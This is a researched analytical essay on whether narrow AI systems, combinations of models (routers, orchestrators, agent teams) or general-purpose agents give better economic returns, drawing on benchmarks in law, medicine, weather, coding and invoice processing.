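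Large general models have a clearer advantage on legal questions. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for good answers, and an AI judge decided which ones each answer met. Two general models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, scored highest, with about 75% of the available points.

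Of the five legal models, four scored below 18%. Most of these were old, and two had been developed mainly for legal systems outside China. The fifth, LegalOne-8B, scored 65%, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2. It has only 8 billion parameters, so a firm could run it on a single processor, whereas the large Kimi models need many. For routine advice, 87% of the leader's score could be good value at a small fraction of the running cost.

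LegalOne compares less well with general models on difficult questions. On the 117 questions where no model reached 75%, LegalOne scored 37%, GPT-5.2 40% and the best general model 51%. The researchers who led the benchmark also helped to create LegalOne, so its score should be treated with some caution. Its success against GPT-5.2 may owe as much to training on Chinese law and language as to specialisation, since the general models that did best on the test are also Chinese.

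### Weather and chess

Narrow models have a firm lead in weather forecasting, mainly because language models are badly suited to the task. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, starts from about 235 million numbers describing temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the globe. It predicts how they will change over the next six hours, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the following six. It can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

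These models are in everyday use, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own, AIFS, alongside its physics simulation since February 2025. But they have mainly been compared with physics simulations and other weather models, so their success shows that narrow AI can be very valuable, but not what a general agent could do with the same data. They also depend on older science. GraphCast was trained on a four-decade record of weather that forecasters had reconstructed by combining observations with a physics model.

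Breadth can also help within the field. Developers trained Microsoft's Aurora on many kinds of atmospheric data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Aurora is much broader than a model built for a single forecast, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

In chess, the narrow program Stockfish plays far better than any human and runs on an ordinary laptop. General language models were still making beginners' mistakes in August 2025, when Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for them. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, which repeatedly gave away its queen. General models have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to make them choose moves unaided, because an agent that can run programs can install Stockfish and play its moves.

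The same is true of weather and many other fields. A general agent can use a narrow model, so it need not do worse than that model on a task if it can detect that the narrow model is better, whereas a system built only from narrow models cannot use a general one. The narrow model's lead still matters commercially, because someone who only wants a chess move or a forecast can get it without paying for the agent.

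### What breadth costs an agent

Having many tools to choose from can also make an agent perform worse. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* using General AgentBench, a set of 496 long tasks in search, coding, reasoning and the use of other software. Ten language models first did each task with only the tools for the task's field. They then did the same tasks with the tools for every field, and had to work out which ones they needed.

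The ten models' average scores fell by 7% to 31%. GPT-5 dropped from 60.9 to 47.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.4 to 45.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not fall on coding but fell by more than 60% on reasoning. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss may have changed. The variation between models suggests that the loss is not an inevitable result of generality.

Extra tools sometimes helped, as when they raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one search test from 16 to 23. In one case Li and colleagues examined, an agent looking for a particular AI model found a tool that searched a catalogue of models directly, which worked better than searching the web. A system that had confined the task to web search would have missed that tool.

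The comparison changes only the model's tools, so it supports giving a general model a narrow role, not replacing it with a narrow model. A firm could give its invoice agent only the invoice tools, or have a router choose a set of tools for each request. A router adds less when the model already copes well with many tools. If every task given the wrong tools failed, the router would have to choose correctly at least 77% of the time to improve GPT-5's results, and at least 93% of the time to improve Claude's.

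### From scores to returns

Calculating the economic return from a higher test score requires knowing what the better answers are worth and what they cost. None of these tests compared systems with equal total budgets. Neither clinical study measured cost per question or followed patients to see whether better answers led to better treatment. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

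The difference in price may matter very little to a physician. Vishwanath's team lists UpToDate Expert AI at about $699 a year. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents a question, including its searches, and a physician asks ten questions on each of 250 working days. The general model would then cost $250 a year, which is $449 less. If the physician's time is worth $150 an hour, UpToDate makes up the difference by saving a little over four seconds per question. A clearer layout or easier references could save that much time, and avoiding a single mistake could also make up the difference. Neither study measured how long physicians needed to read and check each answer before acting on it.

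OpenEvidence is free for its American users, so even a slight advantage in quality gives them a good return. The return to the economy is harder to judge, because advertisers pay for the service and their advertising may influence what physicians prescribe.

Test scores also don't measure performance on cases the designers left out. A retinal model that has only three categories will put every scan into one of them, even if the patient has some other disease. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 scans show a condition outside a narrow model's categories. The narrow model gets 99% of the other 980 right and misses all 20, for a total of about 30 mistakes. A general model gets 95% of the 980 right and detects half of the 20, for a total of 59. The narrow model is the better choice if all mistakes are equally harmful. If missing an unlisted condition does more than about four times as much harm as an ordinary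 mistake, the general model is better, even though it would score lower on any test limited to the listed categories.

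## Experiments that combine several models

The clinic with the retinal scans could use both of its models. If it sent the 980 ordinary scans to the narrow model and the 20 unusual ones to the general model, it would make about 20 mistakes, ten fewer than with the narrow model alone. But the clinic would first need a way to recognise the unusual scans. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by combining language models. Some combinations outperformed every model they contained, and one did so at less than a third of the cost.

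### How a router and an orchestrator handle a request

Imagine that the manufacturer's clerk asks whether to pay the invoice for 90 pumps and freight.

A router converts the message into a list of numbers and uses them to estimate how likely each available model is to handle it correctly. For example, it might estimate 70% for a small model, 93% for a medium one and 97% for a large one. If the firm requires at least 90%, the router sends the message to the medium model, the cheapest one that qualifies. That model then handles the message alone, and the router does not check the answer, so it will not detect a wrong estimate.

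In *Switchcraft*, Microsoft researchers Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router of this general kind for agents that use software tools. They trained a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to pick the cheapest model that will handle the request correctly. Such a classifier can be narrow even if all the models it chooses among are general.

An orchestrator manages a task throughout, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It might start with the warehouse records, which show that 90 pumps arrived, then have a small model search the mailbox for any agreement about freight. Once that model finds the buyer's email, the orchestrator gives both facts to a larger model to determine whether the contract allows part payment. Finally, it writes the reply to the clerk. Working this way lets it recover from mistakes, but every step adds delay and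 expense.

### A small model in charge of larger ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to coordinate several much larger ones. They built this model, Orchestrator-8B, from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the team works at Nvidia. One member, Peter Belcak, had argued that small models could take over much of the work inside agents.

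Training required thousands of tasks with checkable answers, so the team had a language model write them. For each field, the model invented a database, the software functions an agent could use on it, and user requests paired with the correct actions. The team discarded tasks whose supposedly correct actions produced errors and those that language models failed in all eight attempts.

Orchestrator-8B then attempted each task several times. In each attempt it had up to 50 turns, and on each turn it reasoned about what to do, called a tool or model, and read the result. A failed attempt earned nothing, however cheap it was. A successful one earned

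R = p₁ × correctness + p₂ × cheapness + p₃ × speed + a term for the user's preferred tools.

Each quantity runs from 0 for the worst attempt in the group to 1 for the best, and the user's preferences set the weights. For example, a user might give correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else zero. If some attempts fail, the failures earn 0, and a successful attempt earns 1.5 if it is the cheapest in the group or 1 if it is the most expensive. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. The team also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the model could not just memorise which tool to call.

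In the final tests, Orchestrator-8B could search the web and local documents, run Python code, and use field-specific functions, such as looking up a flight's status. It could also call seven other language models. Three were derived specialists, one for code and two for mathematics, and four were general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Su and colleagues listed GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini again as "specialized" models, with instructions to write code.

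The experiments used three tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains very hard questions from many academic fields, FRAMES requires finding and combining facts, and τ²-Bench involves using software functions to help a customer. Every system in the table had the basic tools, and some could also call the other models. Costs and times are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | Can call other models | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents per question | Minutes |
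|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

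Orchestrator-8B scored 2 to 2.5 points higher than GPT-5 alone, at 30% of the cost. With HLE and FRAMES weighted equally, it cost about 16 cents per correct answer and GPT-5 about 55. The lead in accuracy is small, and on τ²-Bench it may not be real, because OpenAI reports 84.2 for GPT-5 and the Orchestrator-8B team could reproduce only 77.7. The saving is much more convincing, though it excludes the cost of building the orchestrator. At 21 cents saved per question, a firm that spent $100,000 building one would recover the money after about 480,000 questions.

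Most of the system's ability came from the models it could call. Even before training, access to them raised Qwen3-8B's HLE score from 4.7 to 30.6. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The untrained model had relied heavily on GPT-5, whereas the trained one called it in only about 40% of steps on τ²-Bench. When GPT-5 coordinated the other models, it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini and scored lower than when it worked alone.

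Su and colleagues also tested Orchestrator-8B with a set of models that it had not been trained with, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Its scores fell to 22.0 on HLE and 48.8 on τ²-Bench, and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better than Claude Opus 4.1 alone, at less than half the cost. But GPT-5 alone had scored higher on all three tests at a lower cost, so the return depended heavily on which general-purpose models were available.

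### Teams of leading models

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has tried to beat the best models by combining them. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two systems, released in June 2026, that customers use as if each were a single model. Both draw on a pool of models that includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The faster system, Fugu, is a router made of a language model and a small extra component that scores each model in the pool. It sends the request to the highest-scoring model and writes no text itself, so it takes little longer than calling that model directly. In a long job, it chooses again at every turn.

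To train it, Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on a large set of questions with known answers. It then turned each model's average score r into a target probability:

pⱼ = exp(rⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ/τ).

A low τ puts nearly all the probability on the best model, and a high τ spreads it more evenly across the models. If three models solve a question in 80%, 60% and 40% of attempts and τ is 0.2, the target probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu learns to reproduce these targets, which contain more information than just the name of the best model.

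A second stage used programming jobs with many steps. The developers made slightly altered copies of Fugu, ran them on the jobs and blended the most successful into the next version. These jobs reveal differences between models that single questions don't. For example, a model may plan well but handle tools badly.

The slower system, Fugu-Ultra, is an orchestrator that writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it specifies the task, the model that should do it, and which earlier results that model may read. The developers restrict what each model can read because later models otherwise tend to follow the first one's approach and contribute little. In training, a plan earned 0 if the software could not interpret it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right one. Unlike the reward in ToolOrchestra, this one does not take cost into account.

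Across 11 tests of coding, science, long documents and customer service, Fugu-Ultra averaged 74.4 and Fugu 71.9, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the best of the three named models. Fugu-Ultra beat all three on seven tests, tied with the best on one and lost narrowly on three. Its biggest leads, of four to five points, were in programming. Sakana AI used the other models' scores from their makers where it could, so small differences mean little.

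The router, Fugu, had mixed results. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 59.0, but would have scored about 69 by always choosing Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, it beat all three models by relying mostly on GPT-5.5 and switching to Claude at critical points in debugging.

Fugu-Ultra's advantage nearly vanished on a longer research job. Fugu-Ultra and three single models each ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours to improve the training of a small language model, and repeated the whole job three times. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

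A few extra points are worth paying for only if failures are expensive enough. Suppose a direct call costs 10 cents and a plan uses five calls. Over 100 tasks, Fugu-Ultra then costs $40 more than GPT-5.5 and succeeds about four more times, so it saves the firm money only if each failure costs more than about $10.

New single models also overtook Fugu-Ultra quickly. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, lists two that did so by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fugu-Ultra's 73.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 82.1. On a test of banking support, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3, while neither Fugu system exceeded 21.7. The test conditions may differ. Sakana AI can also add new models to its pool, so combinations may regain the lead each time. A firm that builds its own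 combination would have to keep adding new models too.

ToolOrchestra and Fugu are good evidence that combining models can be worthwhile, but not that narrow systems alone are enough, because both call general-purpose models and use a language model to assign the work.

### How much a better choice of model could add

Kaliaperumal calculated what a perfect router could gain from six general-purpose models, using 14 tests from OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.6. On each test, the best model counts as 100 and the others score in proportion. A router that always picked the best model would average 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol alone averaged 97.6. A perfect router between only Sol and Claude Fable 5 would gain the full 2.4 points. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best would have cost only 5% less than always choosing the best.

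The results for Fugu are similar. Using the best of the three named models on each test would give an average of 72.8, and GPT-5.5 alone reaches 97% of that. However, these calculations are for a router that uses one model for a whole test. Orchestrator-8B saved far more than 5% by giving cheaper models some of the steps within each job.

Choosing a model separately for each task could also raise accuracy more. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* reports that, of the tasks solved by at least one of its top two models, both solved only 31.7%. If each model solved 40 tasks out of 100, both would solve about 19, and only one would solve each of about 42 others. A router that always chose the right model would then solve 61 tasks. A router that chose at random would solve 40, the same as either model alone, and one that chose correctly on three-quarters of the tasks that only one model could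 solve would solve 50.

KWBench interprets the small overlap as a sign that each model has distinct and consistent strengths. Chance could also explain part of the small overlap, since a model that succeeds only some of the time will solve a different set of tasks on each run. A router can learn to exploit only the consistent strengths.

Attempts to achieve such gains often fail. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, answer hard science questions five times each. They combined the models by using a router, taking the most common answer, or having a general-purpose model judge the answers. They also compared eight ways of choosing which models to include, such as picking the most accurate or those whose correct answers overlapped least.

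Adding models nearly always made the results worse, and most combinations did worse than their best member. Groups from a single model family did best, though often only because their results fell the least. The few other gains were small, such as two points on one test when the judge chose among the most accurate models.

Repeated attempts by a single model worked better than combining different models. On HLE, the best single model scored 29.4% with one answer, 32.2% with the most common of its five answers, and 36.5% with the answer the judge picked from the five. A firm paying for five answers may therefore get better results by asking one strong model five times than by asking five different models.

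This study shares two authors with ToolOrchestra, and the results are compatible. Orchestrator-8B was trained extensively to manage other models and could use tools at every step. Marjanović and colleagues deliberately combined models in simple ways and allowed no tools, so their findings are a warning about adding models casually and do not rule out better designs.

Their results for specialists are less favorable to narrow AI. They compared a physics model and a chemistry model with Llama 3.1 8B, a general model built on the same base. Llama did better in every field of science, especially physics and chemistry. The questions that only a specialist got right were spread fairly evenly across fields, so a router could not have relied on sending chemistry questions to the chemistry model. Specialists also usually failed to beat a general model of a different design in their own fields.

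The comparison shows that further training in a field doesn't guarantee an advantage there, so a firm has to test each specialist before building it into a composition, which adds to the cost. But the comparison covers only three small specialists, all derived from language models, and other specialists have done much better, including MedGemma on medical images.

### Cheap models with help on hard cases

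A combination may also be worth building if it only equals the best model but costs much less. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) matched one of the most capable models on a banking benchmark at 7% of its running cost. He adapted the instructions to each model because the same instructions can lead different models to fail in different ways. In one configuration, a larger model took over in difficult situations. He tried three budget settings and measured success on tasks he had not used for tuning.

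The 7% figure leaves out developers' time, so the comparison did not match total budgets. If the leading model costs 50 cents per case, the cheaper system costs 3.5 cents and saves 46.5 cents. If an engineer spends 120 hours on it at $100 an hour, the firm recovers the $12,000 after about 26,000 cases. The firm would also have to repeat some of the work whenever it changed models.

Nambiar's method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is easy if a job produces a figure that someone can check, but harder if it produces advice. His models work from written instructions, so presumably even the cheap ones are general-purpose as well.

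Another experiment shows how a system might identify the hard cases. Kaliaperumal had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer 100 school mathematics problems four times each, and the most common answer was right on 62. A simple statistical formula then ranked these answers by confidence, based partly on how closely the four attempts agreed. Of the 50 highest-ranked answers, 47 were right, compared with 15 of the other 50.

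A firm could accept the first 50 answers and send the other 50 problems to a larger model. If the larger model were right 96% of the time, the combination would get 95 problems right, one fewer than the larger model alone, and would use the more expensive model half as often. The ranking may work less well on other problems, because Kaliaperumal developed and assessed it on the same 100.

### Compositions with only narrow parts

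No experiment so far has tested a combination of only strictly narrow systems, so there is very little direct evidence on the question that matters most to advocates of narrow AI. The closest is a small study that hardly combines its parts.

In *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) built networks that produce specialist models on demand. Each network reads a few examples of a task and outputs the numerical settings of a small model that does only that task. The small model needs no training of its own, so the process resembles a small version of Drexler's service for building services.

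This approach worked well on simple families of tasks. From a few labelled blood tests, one network produced a specialist model that could distinguish healthy people from those with liver disease. The specialist scored 0.966 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while TabPFN, a leading model for small tables of data, scored 0.967. TabPFN has to process the labelled examples again for every new patient, whereas the specialist can be reused with very little computation.

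The method did badly on richer tasks. A network that adapted a language model to a particular document achieved only about 14% of the improvement that the model got from having the preceding text as input. On visual puzzles, the specialists solved 11.5% of new examples of familiar rules and none of the puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The specialists can also give wrong answers with high confidence outside the range of their training, which would make it hard for a composition to detect when it needs help.

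Howell combined specialists only by averaging their settings. When he averaged the settings for drawing a circle with those for drawing a square, the result was a shape in between. He describes this result as speculative, and it is very different from having one model read an invoice while another checks it.

Qwen3-8B's very low score on HLE without the larger models is only indirect evidence about combining narrow systems. That setup still used a general-purpose model to direct the work, and it had no specialist models to call. HLE also covers many academic fields, whereas a firm would normally combine narrow systems for a job whose steps it already knows.

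## What it costs to join and maintain the parts

A manufacturer that has bought three good invoice models and a router still has to join them into a working system and maintain it, which adds four kinds of cost. Information gets lost or garbled when one part hands its work to the next. The parts use time and computation to coordinate during the job. Engineers have to build and test the connections. Whenever a part or the task changes, someone has to repair and retest the system. A general-purpose agent has some of these costs too, so only the extra cost of having several parts counts against the combination.

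### How errors compound

Small error rates compound over a long job, as in Aguirre's twenty-step example. A ten-step job succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable.

Checking and retrying can recover much of the loss. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, a checker catches 80% of the mistakes, and a second attempt succeeds as often as the first. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 89% of the time. The second attempts add only 4% to the cost of the steps, though the checks may add much more. But a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, such as an illegible scan. If only half of the second attempts succeed, the whole job succeeds 74% of the time.

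A firm can also run several copies of each step and take the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes this general approach, using redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents to improve reliability. With three copies that are each right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time and the ten-step job succeeds 93% of the time, at three times the cost. These figures hold only if the copies make independent mistakes, which copies of one model rarely do.

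When models discuss their answers, they can fail to correct a mistake or settle on a wrong answer together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs on tasks such as medical questions, coding and finance, and found that these two problems caused most of the failures. Many of the failures appeared only after the models had seen each other's first answers. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often discussion helps.

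A general agent also works in steps, and its errors compound in the same way. Only handover errors are unique to compositions. If an agent does ten steps, each 97% reliable, it completes 74% of jobs. A composition with equally reliable steps also has nine handovers, and if each loses something essential 1% of the time, it completes 67%. But if specialisation raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the composition completes 83%, more than the agent.

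Formatting errors in handovers can be very rare. *System 1 agents* (2026) reports that six agents each made between zero and seven malformed tool calls out of roughly 1,800, or at most 0.4%. Errors of meaning are harder to catch because the message looks correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of models that gave a confident forecast because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the invoice office, the program that reads invoices might misread an order number as another valid one, and the next program would compare the invoice with the wrong order.

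### What coordination costs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of coordination. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, design and task set.

In the simplest design, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the third, the agents debate as equals. The fourth adds some direct discussion between agents to the orchestrated design. All four had the same tools and instructions, and matched reasoning budgets.

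The table gives the single agents' average success rate on five of the task sets and the relative change in that rate for the best and worst team designs.

| Tasks | Single agent (% success) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |

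On the sixth set, where agents type commands to a computer, the simplest team gained 2% and the orchestrated team lost 19%. The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%.

The financial questions were easy to split. One agent could read about regulation while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, were harder to split. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the third agent could have seen both instantly. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

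Averaged over tasks, the orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), but took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2. The most complicated design took 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures that predicts 69 turns for a team of six agents and 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four.

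Other kinds of work can support larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. The total cost kept rising as teams grew, so even at that size the eighth agent has to produce enough to justify its added cost. Becker and Murphy described the same trade-off for human specialists, and the best team size again depends on the job.

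An orchestrator can offset some of the overhead it adds by catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that teams without checking amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for orchestrated teams. These figures measure the extra work caused by errors, as estimated from records of the runs. The task failure rate rose much less, from 53% for single agents to 63% for unchecked teams. Orchestrated teams also lost relevant information less often than single agents did. But agents in teams sometimes misinterpreted each other or conflicted over who should do what. These failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in orchestrated teams and 12.4% in the most complicated design.

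The study's firmest result is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse, with small exceptions such as the office tasks. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Today's models are much better, so a single agent probably passes that threshold on many more jobs.

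An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), collected 1,642 records of runs from seven systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. It identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: problems with the system's design, as when agents repeated steps or lost the conversation history; agents working at cross purposes; and missing or faulty checks on the result. Redesigning the systems and adding checks improved the results. The failure rates are out of date because the underlying models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, but a stronger model does not fix a division of work that leaves nobody responsible for the final check.

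Drexler expected customers to combine services from competing providers, an arrangement that makes some of these failures worse. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have different owners and keep some information private. These agents have no shared history to lose, but they are more prone to act on another agent's confirmation without checking it, and some failures arise only when the owners are different.

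All the agents in Kim's and Cemri's studies are general-purpose language models that write to each other in ordinary language. In most of Kim's teams, the agents were copies of the same model in different roles, so these teams had the overhead of dividing the work without any benefit from specialised training. In a system of strictly narrow parts, where one part passes a supplier's name and a total to the next, the parts don't debate, and coordinating them may use almost no computation. But this works only because engineers decided in advance what each part would need to know. The losses on sequential planning are more likely to apply to narrow systems too, since they fit Ngo's point that some work, such as writing an essay, is hard to divide.

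One smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues is more encouraging for combinations. On the web research tasks, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. If this holds more widely, the part that assigns the work need not be the most capable one. But the weak orchestrators were still general-purpose models, and orchestrated teams that mixed strong and weak models usually did worse than teams with only strong ones.

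### Testing parts together

Engineers cannot learn how a composition will perform by testing its parts one at a time. Rui Yang Teo gives an example in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). He and a co-author at MIT ran an experiment with a company that handles over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents to investigate and resolve invoice errors, and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

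The most expensive combination, which paired the strongest reasoning model with a premium document reader, resolved 91% of the invoices without human help, while a budget combination resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved them all. Every failure was in detecting duplicate invoices, which required the model to weigh five competing rules. According to Teo, the strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged.

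This is weak evidence about which models are best, because first and last place differ by only four invoices. If the two combinations were equally good, four such failures would still all fall on one side by chance about one time in eight. Hedging may also be the right behaviour for an accounts office, if it only means that a clerk rechecks a bill that the firm might otherwise pay twice.

The fourth combination gives better evidence about integration. It kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. The reasoning model then used about 68% more computation per invoice than it did with the premium reader, because it had to clean up messy text first. Choosing a reader on its price alone would therefore have been a mistake. If, to use invented prices, the premium reader costs 2 cents per invoice, the cheap one 0.5 cents, and reasoning with the premium reader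 4 cents, the cheap reader saves 1.5 cents but adds 2.7 cents of reasoning.

Teo's team also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor checked each output and could send it back. The supervised design was slower and used more computation, but it resolved exactly the same cases. Teo cautions that the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and that retrying might matter more for ambiguous errors.

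Parts that each work as designed can also cause harm when they interact. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites accidents of this kind and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) recommend both monitoring each step and stress-testing the process from beginning to end. A composition therefore needs more tests than a single model, but its builders can trace faults more easily. If the invoice office pays the wrong amount, an engineer can see whether the reader or the comparison program made the mistake.

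### Upkeep

Firms keep paying for integration after a system is built. In the engineering budget that Svanberg and colleagues used for custom vision systems, each year of maintenance costs about 14% as much as building the system. The more parts a system has, the more often one of them changes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new version of one model can change the behaviour of the whole system, and advises retesting any agent after an update. If a system has four parts and each changes twice a year, the firm faces up to eight rounds of testing a year, compared with two for a single model. Updating several parts at once reduces the number of rounds but makes it harder to tell which update caused a new fault.

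A firm that owns a narrow model can decide when it changes, but a firm that rents a general-purpose model often can't. Benthall and Clark note that a provider's updates can disrupt the applications built on its model. A combination of only narrow models running on the firm's own machines avoids this problem, but so does a general model with downloadable weights.

A change in the task, such as the new customs levy, can also affect several parts of a composition. The invoice reader needs another field, the model that chooses accounts needs another code, and the comparison program has to stop treating the levy as an overcharge. A general agent may need only an extra paragraph of instructions and a test on some invoices. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the growth of agent systems with that of firms, which at first gain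 from size and later lose from it. It lists maintenance among the costs to watch.

### Scaffolds and the next model

Even a scaffold that works well can lose its value when a better model arrives. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the heavy calculations inside AI models. Experts often spend weeks tuning one kernel, so several groups have built specialised agents that surround a general-purpose model with expert knowledge, testing tools and a prescribed workflow.

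Chen's team gave a general agent only a goal and some constraints. The agent had to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one, without looking at that kernel's code, and devise its own tests. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the main model, it beat human-maintained software libraries on eight of ten types of calculation and the best published kernels from specialised agents on five of nine.

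Those published kernels came from different models, so the team also ran Fable 5.1 inside its own reconstruction of one expert scaffold, KDA-0.5. The table gives average speeds as multiples of a reference kernel's speed.

| Task | Goal only | Expert scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| One input size at a time | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| All the required input sizes in one job | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The scaffold gave no overall gain on single targets, but it made the kernels 37% faster when one job had to cover many sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model still has trouble dividing a broad job into sensible pieces, though they did not test this explanation. Their reconstruction of KDA may also perform worse than the original. On nine of the tasks, the kernels released by KDA's makers averaged 1.29, against 1.20 for the goal-only agent and 0.91 for the reconstruction.

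Some parts of the scaffold remained more useful than others. Adding a library of expert knowledge to the goal-only agent did not consistently help, and a prescribed two-agent workflow made one of three kernels much slower. But telling the agent to use a standard performance-measuring tool made all three faster. Compulsory tests were also useful. Every kernel Fable 5.1 produced inside the scaffold passed an independent check, whereas 4 of 26 goal-only kernels for the less-studied calculations failed.

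Over three successive models, the goal-only agent's speed on single targets rose from 0.51 to 0.67 to 1.18, without its users building anything new. The scaffolded agent improved from 0.65 to 0.87 to 0.97 on the broader task. Because the two tasks differ, the figures do not show exactly when the scaffold stopped being worthwhile. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing a scaffold with a goal-only agent again whenever the model changes.

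This makes scaffolding a risky investment for a firm. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 on a scaffold that saves $5,000 a month compared with a plain agent, so it needs a year to recover the money. If a new model makes the plain agent just as good after six months, the firm has lost $30,000. Tests hold their value better because the firm also needs them to judge the new model.

A strictly narrow composition faces a different risk. A new general model improves the rival general agent without improving the composition's router or connections, though it doesn't make them redundant from within either. The experiment also gives some support to narrow products. The fastest kernels came from having the general agent write a separate program for each input size, so specialised programs were faster even though a general system wrote them.

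### Fitting a system to a workplace

Using a general system still involves the cost of teaching it how a particular firm works. At the company in Teo's test, one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67%. He attributes the gap to mundane obstacles, including suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that existing systems can't handle. A better model may be able to deal with these, but somebody first has to give it the local rules.

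That work is hard enough to serve as a test for AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has models build an agent that screens supplier invoices and flags the ones a person should review. The model isn't given the rule for deciding which invoices to flag, and the examples omit several types of fault, so it has to learn the rule by questioning the customer, as a consultant would.

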